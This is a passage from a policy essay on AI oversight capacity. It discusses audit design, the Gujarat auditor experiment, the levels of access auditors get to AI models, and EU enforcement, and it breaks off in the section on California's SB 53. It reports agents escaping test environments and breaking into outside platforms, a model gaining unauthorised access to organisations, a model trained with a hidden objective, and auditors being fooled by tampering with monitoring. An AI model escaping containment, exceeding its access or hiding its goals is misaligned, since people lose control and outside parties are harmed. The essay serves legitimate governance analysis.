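They also divide the work among people who see different parts of the system. In a hospital that uses AI to look for bleeding in brain scans, a radiologist can correct the report on one patient. Only someone who compares results over several weeks is likely to notice that the software has started to miss small bleeds, and only the developer may be able to retrain it. A compliance officer can insist on the retraining. A rule that requires "a human" to check each scan would cover only the radiologist's role.

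The framework draws on research in several fields, but nobody has yet shown that hospitals that follow it have fewer accidents. Its conditions overlap with the EU's AI Act. Under Article 14, makers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can understand their limits, stay alert to the risk of over-relying on them, and override or stop them. Organisations that use the systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. This is much better than simply requiring a human reviewer, but an organisation could keep complete records of its overseers' training without measuring how many errors they catch.

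Organizations can measure how well human reviewers catch errors. Airport security software inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of real luggage and records whether the screener notices. A bank or hospital could similarly mix known errors into a reviewer's ordinary work, provided it removed them before they affected anyone.

### Institutions that look right and don't work

Governments, too, can adopt a form without its function. *Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2012) describes two processes to try to explain how poor countries and their donors can spend decades on reform while governments remain barely able to carry out basic tasks.

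Isomorphic mimicry means copying the form of institutions that work elsewhere without acquiring their function. A government agency can win support by showing results or by resembling a successful agency abroad. Resemblance is quicker, and a donor can easily verify that a country has passed a model law or held training sessions. If donors reward these things, an official who copies a law in a few months may do better than one who spends years building a competent inspectorate.

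Premature load bearing means giving a new institution tasks that are too hard, too early. The institution then fails in public and loses political support, and its staff lose the chance to learn on easier work. Mimicry makes this more likely, because an agency that copies the structure of a Danish ministry looks ready to do the same work.

Mozambique reformed its public finances after its civil war, with new budget laws and an advanced computer system. On a scorecard that donors use, it did better than every other African country in the comparison except South Africa and Mauritius. But it averaged a B for laws and procedures and only a C for putting them into practice. Little information came back from schools, clinics and other services about how they spent their money. Ministry officials complained that the new system required management skills they didn't have and that nobody had asked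 them what they needed. The reform did help money move through the government more efficiently than before.

The evidence that such problems are widespread is weaker than the evidence from individual cases. Pritchett and colleagues calculate how long countries would need to match Singapore if they kept improving at their average pace since independence. On a scale where Somalia scores 1 and Singapore 10, Myanmar scored 2.5 in 2008 after 60 years, a gain of 0.025 a year. At that pace, it would need another 300 years to gain the remaining 7.5 points. The calculation illustrates how slow progress has been, but war, poverty and bad rulers could also explain the slow pace. They also accept that copying works well for some things, such as vaccines.

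### AI strategies in Bangladesh, Ghana, Rwanda and Indonesia

Chowdhury and Das (2026), both former civil servants from Bangladesh, make a similar argument about AI in *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce*. The title is a little misleading, because they mainly discuss policies and strategies, which set out what a government intends to do. They compare these plans with the bodies that existed in April 2026.

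| Country | Document | Planned body | Status in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | AI policy released in early 2026 | Seven regulators and an oversight committee with court-like powers | Proposed |
| Ghana | AI strategy launched in 2023, approved by cabinet in February 2026 | Responsible AI Office | Did not exist |
| Rwanda | AI policy approved in April 2023 | Responsible AI Office | Not open |
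| Indonesia | AI strategy launched in 2020 | AI Ethics Council | Did not exist |

The missing bodies are stronger evidence of mimicry in Indonesia than in Ghana or Bangladesh. Indonesia had had almost six years to create its council. Ghana's cabinet had approved the strategy only two months earlier, and Bangladesh's policy was just as new, so their governments may not have had time.

Chowdhury and Das give a budget only for Rwanda. The government put the cost of its policy at $76.5 million over five years and had raised $1.2 million, or less than 2%, by 2023, the year it approved the policy. That figure doesn't include any money raised since. Rwanda has done better on some foundations. The share of people using the internet rose from 26% in 2020 to 62% in 2024, and the policy concentrates on a few problems such as healthcare and farming.

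Bangladesh seems most at risk of premature load bearing. Its policy calls for mandatory impact assessments of high-risk systems, but the government's main databases cannot exchange data. Chowdhury and Das expect a planned data authority to begin with about a dozen officials on loan from another department, most of whom have no background in machine learning. If each assessment took one person a month to check, a dozen officials could check 144 a year across the country's banks, hospitals and ministries, and would have no time to investigate anything else.

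One recommendation is to start with government databases that work together, one well-funded regulator, training for civil servants, and rules for two or three sectors. This fits the theory of premature load bearing well, because a small regulator can learn by supervising loan software before it has to supervise the whole economy. But it would leave people in other sectors with little protection in the meantime.

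*Strategy as Governance* (Yilma and Wodajo, 2025) offers a reason to judge strategies more gently. The EU also began with a strategy, in 2018, and did not pass its AI Act until 2024. But few African governments seem to be taking the next step. Close to a dozen had adopted AI strategies or policies, but Yilma and Wodajo found proposed AI laws only in Morocco and Ethiopia. The African Union's continental strategy was also meant to give African governments a common position in United Nations negotiations, which it could do without any new regulator.

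Passing a law does not guarantee a suitable regulator. Ethiopia's draft law resembles the EU's and would give enforcement powers to the Ethiopian AI Institute. The institute also develops and markets AI products, so it could end up regulating its competitors.

Rich governments have similar problems. EU member states had to meet a set of deadlines for enforcing the AI Act in August 2025, but only eight of the 27 had formally designated their enforcement bodies, according to Chowdhury and Das. Unlike poorer governments, the other 19 could borrow staff from experienced regulators they already had in areas such as product safety and privacy.

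### Could more rules mean less control?

Frimpong (2026), in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, goes further than the idea that rules can be empty, and proposes that regulation can reduce an organisation's control over its AI systems. The paper presents this as a theory for others to test and offers no measurements of its own. It describes four ways it could happen:

- Fragmentation. The organisation spreads responsibility for AI across so many departments that nobody clearly has the authority to decide.
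- Symbolic expansion. It sets up ethics committees and similar bodies that have no power over the systems.
- Externalisation. It remains legally accountable for systems that outside suppliers build, update and control.
- Paralysis. So many people have a say that the organisation cannot act when it needs to.

Frimpong gives the example of AI that decides on loans. Technology staff run it, compliance staff interpret the regulations, lawyers manage the liability, another team looks after the data, and branch managers apply the results. If the system starts rejecting good customers, each group may assume another will deal with the problem.

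Whether extra departments weaken control depends on what each one is allowed to do. If all five must agree before the bank can switch the system off, and each independently has an 80% chance of agreeing within a day, the chance of a shutdown that day is 0.8^5, or about 33%. If any one of the five can switch it off alone, the chance is 1 − 0.2^5, or more than 99.9%, though this arrangement would also cause more false alarms. Both arrangements involve five departments, so a regulator could demand more oversight without slowing the bank down.

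The hypothesis is also hard to test because the effect of rules is difficult to separate from the effect of AI itself. A bank that rents a model from an outside company loses some control whether or not anyone regulates it. The most heavily regulated banks may also have the most complicated systems, and could have less control for that reason alone. A fair test would measure how quickly similar organisations can stop a faulty system, before and after new rules apply to some of them. Because the EU postponed its high-risk rules, researchers have until December 2027 to take the first measurements.

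### How an empty promise can become binding

The best evidence that empty commitments can still matter comes from human rights treaties. In *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (2005), Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui studied government repression around the world from 1976 to 1999. They found that governments often ratified treaties for show, and that repression sometimes got worse afterwards. But governments tended to treat people better where citizens had more links to international civil society groups. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui called this the "paradox of empty promises". A government signs because it risks little by doing so, but activists can then cite a standard it has publicly accepted.

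Czechoslovakia's communist government, for example, ratified the two main United Nations human rights covenants in 1975 and published them the following year. In January 1977 more than 200 citizens signed Charter 77, which listed ways the state was breaking these commitments. The government harassed and jailed signatories, and the regime survived until 1989, when the Soviet Union's refusal to defend it contributed far more to its fall than any treaty did. Still, the covenants had given critics a demand that officials could not easily call foreign or illegal.

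Later research complicates both halves of the paradox. Christopher Fariss (2014) argued that human rights monitors had become stricter over time, so that the same conduct earned a worse rating in 1999 than in 1976. After correcting for this, Fariss found that governments that ratified the treaty against torture tended to have better records. However, Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2007) found that treaties did not improve the behaviour of the most repressive governments, even many years later. Beth Simmons (2009) found the greatest benefits in countries that were neither stable democracies nor stable dictatorships, where people had both a reason to use a treaty and some freedom to do so.

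An AI commitment is more likely to become binding if critics can show that the adopter has broken it. Ugwumba's *Why ‘Development’ Is the Wrong Regulatory Concept for African AI Governance* criticises African strategies for relying on the word "development", which can justify both independence from foreign technology companies and partnership with them. Nigeria's strategy drew on a Google report that recommended policies favourable to cloud computing, which Google sells. Critics can do little with a promise of "development-oriented" rules for workers. If the promise were instead to pay outsourced AI workers the same minimum wage as people in equivalent local jobs, a union could compare the wages. Similarly, any journalist can ask whether Ghana has opened the Responsible AI Office it promised.

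Critics also need some means of applying pressure. Job applicants in New York City cannot sue under the hiring law, but state auditors pressed the city's consumer and worker protection department to enforce it better. The law firm WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) tells businesses to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department in general, now that it has more money and staff.

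Researchers could check whether the hiring law is having more effect by repeating the students' search of the 391 employers, which found 18 audits. A large rise would be good evidence that enforcement had begun to work. But if the number stayed at 18, nobody could tell whether the other employers were ignoring the law or had kept their software's score at 33%.

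## Which features show real oversight capacity

If a New York City employer has not published a bias audit, outsiders need evidence that a noncompliant employer would find hard to produce in order to tell whether it is exempt from the hiring law or ignoring it. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explains when such evidence can exist, using the example of an employer who cannot see how good job applicants are.

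### When a visible feature counts as evidence

In Spence's example, some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2. The employer sees only their education, so suppose it pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Each unit costs weaker workers 1, in money and effort, and stronger workers 0.5. A weaker worker who studied would keep 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is less than the 1 they get without studying. A stronger worker who studied would keep 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, so only the stronger workers study. The employer can therefore identify them by their education, even though in this example it doesn't make them more productive.

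If a unit of education cost every worker 0.5, they would all study and the employer could not tell the stronger workers from the weaker ones. Raising the requirement to 1.9 units would still separate the two groups, but the stronger workers would keep only 1.05 and the employer would learn nothing more than before. Similarly, a regulator that doubles the required length of a risk report may burden careful companies without learning more about them.

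A feature of a governance framework is evidence of oversight capacity only if it is harder to display without that capacity. Suppose there are 100 careful AI developers and 100 careless ones, and 90 of the careful ones and 80 of the careless ones sign a safety pledge. Of the 170 that sign, 90 are careful, so by Bayes' rule a signature raises the chance that a developer is careful from 50% to only 53%. More pledges would add little, because a careless developer that signs one will probably sign the rest. Now suppose that 60 careful developers and 10 careless ones agree to unannounced inspections. Agreeing to inspections then raises the chance that a developer is careful from 50% to about 86%, because 60 of the 70 that agree are careful.

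The inspection figures apply only when developers can choose whether to accept inspections. If a law requires every developer to accept them, regulators can no longer use acceptance to tell careful developers from careless ones, and have to rely on what the inspectors find.

### Which promises companies keep

Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* studied American industrial facilities that committed to police their own compliance with environmental regulation. On average, these facilities went on to have fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and regulators scrutinised them less. But both effects appeared only among facilities that had usually obeyed the law, so there was no evidence that the commitment was a useful signal from the others.

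*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examined what makes companies keep their commitments to regulate themselves, using data on facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities with poor records were less likely to keep their commitments, while those that regulators watched closely were more likely to. Ruvinsky, in *Virtue or Else*, sums up this influence as regulators' "watchful eyes more than their shaking fists". Short and Toffel still concluded that self-regulation cannot replace ordinary enforcement, which makes sense if the companies that most need to change are the least likely to keep their commitments.

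Audits can be symbolic too. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories that supply international companies. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory rather than the buyer paid for the audit, when they had audited the factory before, and when they had less training. Factories that pay for their own audits may differ in other ways, so this is only suggestive evidence that who pays affects what auditors report.

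### The Gujarat experiment

Much stronger evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting factories have had to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. On paper, the system had serious safeguards. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports.

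Regulators, auditors and factories all said the audit reports were unreliable, according to *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a textile factory cost roughly 40,000. At the lower price, many auditors probably skipped some measurements.

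Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change the system for about half of 473 factories, which they chose at random. The experiment ran for two years and changed four things:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central pool paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
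- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the engineers also checked a sample of factories that had stayed under the old system. Auditors there had reported only 7% of particulate readings (soot and dust) above the legal limit, but the engineers found 59% above it. The auditors had mostly chosen numbers just under the limit, presumably because those looked believable.

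| | Factory hires the auditor | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' particulate readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly when the factory was not their customer. The improvement therefore did not come simply from better auditors choosing to join the reformed system.

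Factories under the reformed system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories, so the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The dirtiest factories probably responded most because they faced the harshest penalties if their pollution was reported accurately. The regulator warned of closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of its actions on readings over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% on readings up to one and a half times the limit.

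The effect on pollution is less certain than the effect on honesty. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories under the old system, and shrinks to about 0.11 standard deviations when Duflo and colleagues cap the highest 1% of readings. They tested the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed, although reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began. Over a longer period, the engineers doing the repeat checks might have begun colluding with auditors. Still, the researchers tentatively estimate benefits of $7,300 per factory, against costs of $1,300.

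Random assignment and central payment of auditors could transfer to AI fairly directly. Repeat checks are harder because two AI auditors may disagree about what to measure, whereas two engineers can measure the same chimney with the same equipment. A regulator could start with narrower tasks that have a right answer, such as rerunning a company's own safety test to check the reported result.

### Six features and their cheap imitations

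The Gujarat results suggest what to look for in each part of oversight capacity: information, judgement and power. The auditors had certificates and a standard form under both systems, but honest reporting depended on who chose and paid them and whether anyone checked their work. Pollution decreased where the regulator tended to act.

| Feature | Imitation that costs little | How to tell them apart |
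|---|---|---|
| Access beyond what the company selects | A demonstration or a folder of documents that the company prepared | Ask for a log or a model version chosen at random |
| Auditors that the company neither picks nor pays | An outside firm that the company hires and can replace | Find out who signs the contract and who can end it |
| Staff able to judge the evidence | Reviewers with a training certificate and a checklist | Give them cases with known faults |
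| Power to delay or stop | A committee without a veto | Find out who can overrule it |
| A record of having used that power | Fines for trivial breaches, or delays that the company wanted anyway | Compare the record with known serious violations |
| A way for outsiders to report failures | An inbox that nobody has to answer | Send a test report and follow what happens |

Access matters because a company usually runs many systems. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a model in use and one lacks safeguards. If the developer chooses five for the audit, it can keep the bad one out. If the auditor picks five at random, the chance of including it is 25%. That chance would be higher if an employee could tell the auditor where to look, which is one reason to have a reporting channel.

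A committee with a veto meets Spence's condition well, because a company that might knowingly release a dangerous model to beat a competitor gives up much more by accepting the veto than a company that would never release one. An advisory committee requires the same few meetings from both, so its existence is almost no evidence of which kind of company set it up. The veto also needs protection, because a chief executive who can dismiss the members or reverse their decision has given up very little.

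A lawyer can find a veto in a company's bylaws, but it is harder for an outsider to tell whether staff are competent. New York City's enforcement department missed most of the potential problems in the bias audits it reviewed, and nobody knew until state auditors did the same work. Test cases would let a regulator measure how much its staff miss before those failures cause harm.

Outside reports supply information that scheduled inspections can miss. Short, one of the self-policing researchers, told Ruvinsky that activists can provide "another set of eyeballs". In AI, employees will often know more than activists because they can see failed tests and overruled objections. A reporting channel has to reach someone who can act, and it has to protect the person who uses it.

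These features depend on each other. Suppose an overseer has a 90% chance of seeing evidence of a serious fault, a 90% chance of understanding it, and only a 10% chance of acting on it. The chance of stopping the fault is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 8%. Perfect access would raise this only to 9%, while a 50% chance of acting would raise it to about 40%. A framework that adds reporting duties can therefore do little good if nobody is willing or able to act on the reports.

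### Levels of access in AI audits

An auditor with black-box access can put questions to an AI system and read its answers, but sees nothing inside it. When Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, reviewed the field, voluntary outside audits of the most advanced private models had mostly worked this way, as far as the public knew. They compared it with three deeper kinds of access:

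- Grey-box access shows some of the system's internal workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word.
- White-box access covers everything inside the model, including its parameters, and lets the auditor train it further.
- Outside-the-box access covers the surrounding information, such as training data, code, documents and the developer's own test results.

By asking questions alone, an auditor can test only a tiny share of what users might ask. If an auditor asks 10,000 random questions and gets no harmful answers, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. A service that answers 100 million similar questions a day could still give up to 30,000 harmful answers. Attackers also don't choose their questions at random, and a developer that knows the auditor's questions can train the model to answer those well without fixing the underlying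 fault.

Black-box auditors also can't test the parts of a system separately. If the system refuses to explain how to make a poison, they can't tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked its answer. The difference matters if thieves copy the model, because they will leave the filter behind. With white-box access, an auditor can test the model alone and calculate which changes to a question would make a harmful answer more likely. The auditor can also train the model on a few harmful examples to find out whether its safety training removed harmful abilities or only hid them.

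Anthropic researchers later tested this argument in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). They trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. Four teams and one model are a small sample, but a regulator could use the same method to test auditors by planting faults in a model and checking which auditors find them.

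*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit needs at least black-box access. The auditor tests the actual system, so the results reflect how it behaves in practice, and the risks are smaller than with deeper access. This is consistent with Casper and colleagues' argument, because the minimum may not be enough for every audit. An auditor who can submit thousands of invented CVs to a hiring tool may learn most of what a job applicant would want to know, but an auditor needs to see much more to check a developer's claim that nobody could use its model to make a weapon.

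Recent proposals try to match the depth of evaluators' access to the claim being checked. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access without saying what that means in practice. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) offers a set of access levels to fill this gap. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for auditing a whole company.

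| Level | Typical time and access | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model and a few internal documents | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | Months; some model internals, samples of training logs, and interviews with staff | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
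| 3. High | Several years; full access to all models, and authority to examine any decision | Very sophisticated deception, for example by tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous; checks on the computer hardware, and unannounced visits | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

A level describes how sure the auditor can be, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could be highly confident that a developer's safeguards are poor. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought auditors could already work at level 1 and might reach level 2 by mid-year. They recommended level 1 for all developers of advanced models and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible, but might become so during 2027 with enough investment.

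Auditing the whole company avoids what Brundage and colleagues call "abstraction errors", in which an auditor draws a wrong conclusion about the company from a correct finding about one part. For example, a public chatbot may be well protected while employees use a more powerful model with no safeguards. An audit's conclusion can also become false as systems change. If a developer updates its system every week and each update has a 2% chance of making the conclusion false, the chance that the conclusion still holds after six months is 0.98^26, or about 59%. Brundage and colleagues therefore want certificates to lapse automatically when a system changes in an important way.

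Independence is the main weakness of the two levels within reach. Brundage and colleagues do not require auditors to be paid by someone other than the audited company until level 3, so an auditor at level 2 may still depend on the company for money. They do ask for safeguards such as a waiting period before staff move between auditors and developers. Even at level 4, auditors cannot stop a release themselves, although a regulator, insurer or large customer could act on their findings. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems, which gives them useful experience but also an interest in a larger market for audits.

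### Objections to stronger oversight

AI companies have good reason to guard their models, since a leak could help competitors and criminals, and each additional person with access adds some risk. But auditors don't need to take a copy away. Casper and colleagues suggest letting them run tests on the developer's computers or work in a secure room on site. The International Atomic Energy Agency already has more than 300 inspectors whom it sends into nuclear facilities. In another arrangement, auditors write their tests on a mock model and the developer runs them on the real one.

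Casper and colleagues also note that developers regularly hire researchers from their competitors, who may take more know-how with them than an auditor would. Remote testing is less mature. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried software that protects both the model and the auditor's questions, but only on small systems not in commercial use. Security concerns therefore justify controlling where and how auditors work, but they are a poor reason to let the company choose what auditors see. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor can say so in the report, as financial auditors do.

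The cost of an audit matters much more to small companies. A $1 million level 2 audit would add less than 2% to the cost of a training run that uses $70 million of computing. A $300,000 audit would take a tenth of the revenue of a company that brings in $3 million a year. Regulators could reserve deep audits for the most capable or widely used systems, but they would have to decide which systems qualify.

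Money cannot quickly fix the shortage of experts. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on evaluating the safety of the most advanced models. If 300 of them were available and a level 2 audit took six people four months, they could complete 150 a year, which is plenty for the leading developers. They could cover only 15 companies at level 3 if each audit took 20 people all year. Many experts also own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar a lead auditor from owning shares in the company under audit, but would allow specialists who own its shares to assist if they disclose them.

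Auditors may also grow too close to the companies they audit. An evaluator who publishes an embarrassing finding may not get early access to the next model. Financial auditors often cap the share of their income that can come from one client, typically at 10 or 15%. Such a cap would be hard to apply in an industry this small, because a firm that earned all its income equally from six developers would get about 17% from each. Insurers, an industry levy or a fund run by a regulator could pay the auditors instead. Brundage and colleagues say there is little evidence on which would work best, but want progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

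The American government has so far taken a different route. In September 2026, six AI companies signed a White House accord that relies on independent audits and internal controls. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the accord as self-regulation. The companies have agreed to hire their outside auditors by December 31, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

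People who sell audits are among the accord's critics. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors, and a working auditor warns in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that careless auditors can undercut careful ones. Both critics would benefit from rules that keep out cheaper rivals, but careless auditors do seem to have undercut careful ones in Gujarat, where the usual price of an audit was too low to cover the measurements.

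Random assignment would reduce this pressure, but an auditor may need months to understand a large AI developer, so changing auditors every year would waste much of that work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases. A regulator could assign an auditor for three years, for example, and have a second firm recheck some of its findings without warning.

Strong powers can also go unused. Gujarat's regulator could always strike off dishonest auditors, yet false reports were routine. An unused power is evidence of a weak overseer only if there were known violations to punish. If a regulator acts on half of all serious violations, the chance that it would ignore five in a row is 0.5^5, or about 3%, so five known serious violations with no response are strong evidence that it won't act.

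Drills are a better way to test an overseer of the most dangerous AI systems than waiting for five violations. Regulators and companies can run them, as hospitals and power stations do for emergencies. A regulator might order a developer, without warning, to take a model offline for an hour, and record how long that takes and who objects. This would show whether anyone knows how to carry out the order, but not whether the regulator would give it with billions of dollars at stake.

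## What current AI frameworks can see and stop

An overseer that has never used a power may be unwilling to use it, or may have received it only recently. These two explanations are easy to confuse in late 2026 because several important AI rules are new or have not yet taken effect. In the table, "not yet" means a law or promise takes effect later, while "unused" means an overseer already has a power but has not used it. The ratings are as of early December 2026, and the last row covers American medical device regulation for comparison.

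| Framework | Access | Independence | Expertise | Power to stop | Use of that power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Strong | Strong | Partial | Strong for models on the market, disputed for models in testing | Has demanded information; other powers unused |
| EU rules for high-risk systems | Not yet | Weak for most uses | Uneven | Not yet | Not yet |
| California's SB 53 | Weak | Partial | Untested | Fines, but no power to block a release | One lawsuit pending |
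| New York's RAISE Act | Not yet | Not yet | Untested | Not yet | Not yet |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Not yet | Audits from 2028 | Untested | Not yet | Not yet |
| White House accord | Not yet | Weak | Untested | None | None |
| Paris Call | Weak | Weak | Untested | None | None |
| Company safety frameworks | Strong for insiders, weak for outsiders | Weak | Strong | Strong, but the company can waive it | Occasional |
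| ISO/IEC 42001 certification | Partial | Weak | Partial | Can only withdraw a certificate | Little public record |
| American medical device rules | Strong before sale, weaker after | Strong | Strong but shrinking | Strong | Regular |

### The EU's AI Office

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Developers' duties began in August 2025, but until August 2, 2026 the Office could only ask them to cooperate. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes what it can do now:

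- Demand technical documents, summaries of training data and other records.
- Evaluate a model itself or send independent experts, with access that can include source code.
- Require a developer to fix a breach or reduce a risk and, in the most serious cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €30 billion could owe up to €900 million. A company can be fined just for refusing a request for information, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The EU had earlier spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model but had no power to require it.

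Evaluators therefore have strong access to models, at least on paper. The detailed procedure, which took effect on August 10, covers how developers must provide that access and how the Commission chooses the experts. The Future of Life Institute reproduces it on its *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page.

Examiners are also highly independent, because developers neither choose nor pay them. In June, the European Commission appointed a panel of 60 outside experts, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They serve for two years and declare their interests. A formal alert from the panel can lead to an evaluation.

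The Office has only partial expertise because it is small for its job. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the Office had 145 staff in July, including 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. According to Agence Europe, its first requests went to more than 30 developers, so it has about one safety specialist for each. The Commission has proposed another 38 posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Christoph cites a report by Pour Demain, a think tank, that recommended at least 160 people for this work by 2030.

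### What the AI Office has done so far

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, three weeks after its powers began. The requests asked how developers secure their models, monitor their use and let outsiders evaluate them. The Office has also opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers.

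The Office then looked more closely at OpenAI and Anthropic. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In a separate case, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the Office documents. The Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

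A Commission spokesman said in September that the EU could recall models "in extreme cases" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But the Commission has not publicly used its powers to evaluate a model, restrict one or fine a developer.

Four months is too short a time to conclude that it never will. The EU's rules for the largest online platforms began in August 2023. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months, but took until December 2025 to fine the company €120 million. The AI Office also prefers to start with what it calls "technical compliance dialogues", according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). These could resolve some problems faster than a formal case, though outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a dialogue was making progress. American pressure may matter as well. When the Commission announced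 an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price".

Late or missing incident reports will be an early test of the Office. In May, OpenAI's models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a site that distributes software packages. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission has admitted OpenAI failed to file the required report. OpenAI agents also occupied a disused German wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts on it. OpenAI filed a report on the wiki, but the Commission would not say when it was filed, according to *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* (The Next Web).

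The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives developers between 2 and 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on its severity. Both of these incidents happened before the EU's AI Office could impose fines, so leniency about them would be weaker evidence that it is unwilling to act than leniency about the next one.

### Can the EU stop a model that is still in testing?

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to a model before its release. The Act mostly regulates products, and it exempts research and testing done before a product reaches the market. But the European Commission says developers of the most advanced models must manage serious risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus.

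Even if the Commission is right, its strongest power, recalling a model, is badly suited to these incidents. It can't usefully recall a model that was never on sale, and a developer can say that it has shut the model down and moved on to another. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin, who raised that problem, suggests that regulators spell out the safeguards they could demand, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the developer fixes the fault. Such an order would address the cause more directly than a recall, but it depends on the Commission's reading of the law surviving a court challenge.

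### The postponed high-risk rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed most of the AI Act's high-risk duties. Duties for uses such as hiring, education and credit scoring were moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. Duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, machinery and toys were moved from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. The regulation did not change the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models.

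Unfinished technical standards were a large part of the reason. For example, the Act requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and without a standard a small firm would have had to devise its own test and hope that regulators agreed. Another reason, according to the regulation's preamble, was that member states were late in setting up their authorities and the bodies that check products.

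The delay spares firms some wasted work, but it rewards the institutions that missed their deadlines. The Commission had proposed that the rules start when the standards were ready, or in December 2027 at the latest. The final version has fixed dates, which are easier to plan around. If the standards are late again, the EU will have to choose between postponing the rules again and enforcing them without the standards.

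National regulators don't have these powers yet, so they haven't neglected them. But the design has a weakness that more time won't fix. Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that makers of high-risk systems mostly assess themselves, and that the Act requires an outside body to assess them only for biometric identification. Expertise will probably also vary a lot between countries. Spain created a central AI agency, while Finland divided the work among its existing regulators.

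The EU's high-risk rules handle exemptions better than New York City's hiring law, under which nobody can tell an exempt employer from one that ignores the law. If a maker thinks its system is exempt despite having a listed use, it must write down why, and national authorities can ask to see this assessment. The maker must also register the system in an EU database, a requirement that the 2026 regulation simplified but kept.

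Under the same regulation, the AI Office will also supervise most AI systems whose makers built the underlying model, as well as AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. The preamble says that the Commission should give the Office "adequate" resources, but leaves the amount to the normal budget process.

### California, New York and Illinois

The best feature of California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is that it legally requires a large developer to follow the safety framework it publishes. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The developer can still rewrite the framework, but it must publish and justify any material change within 30 days. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

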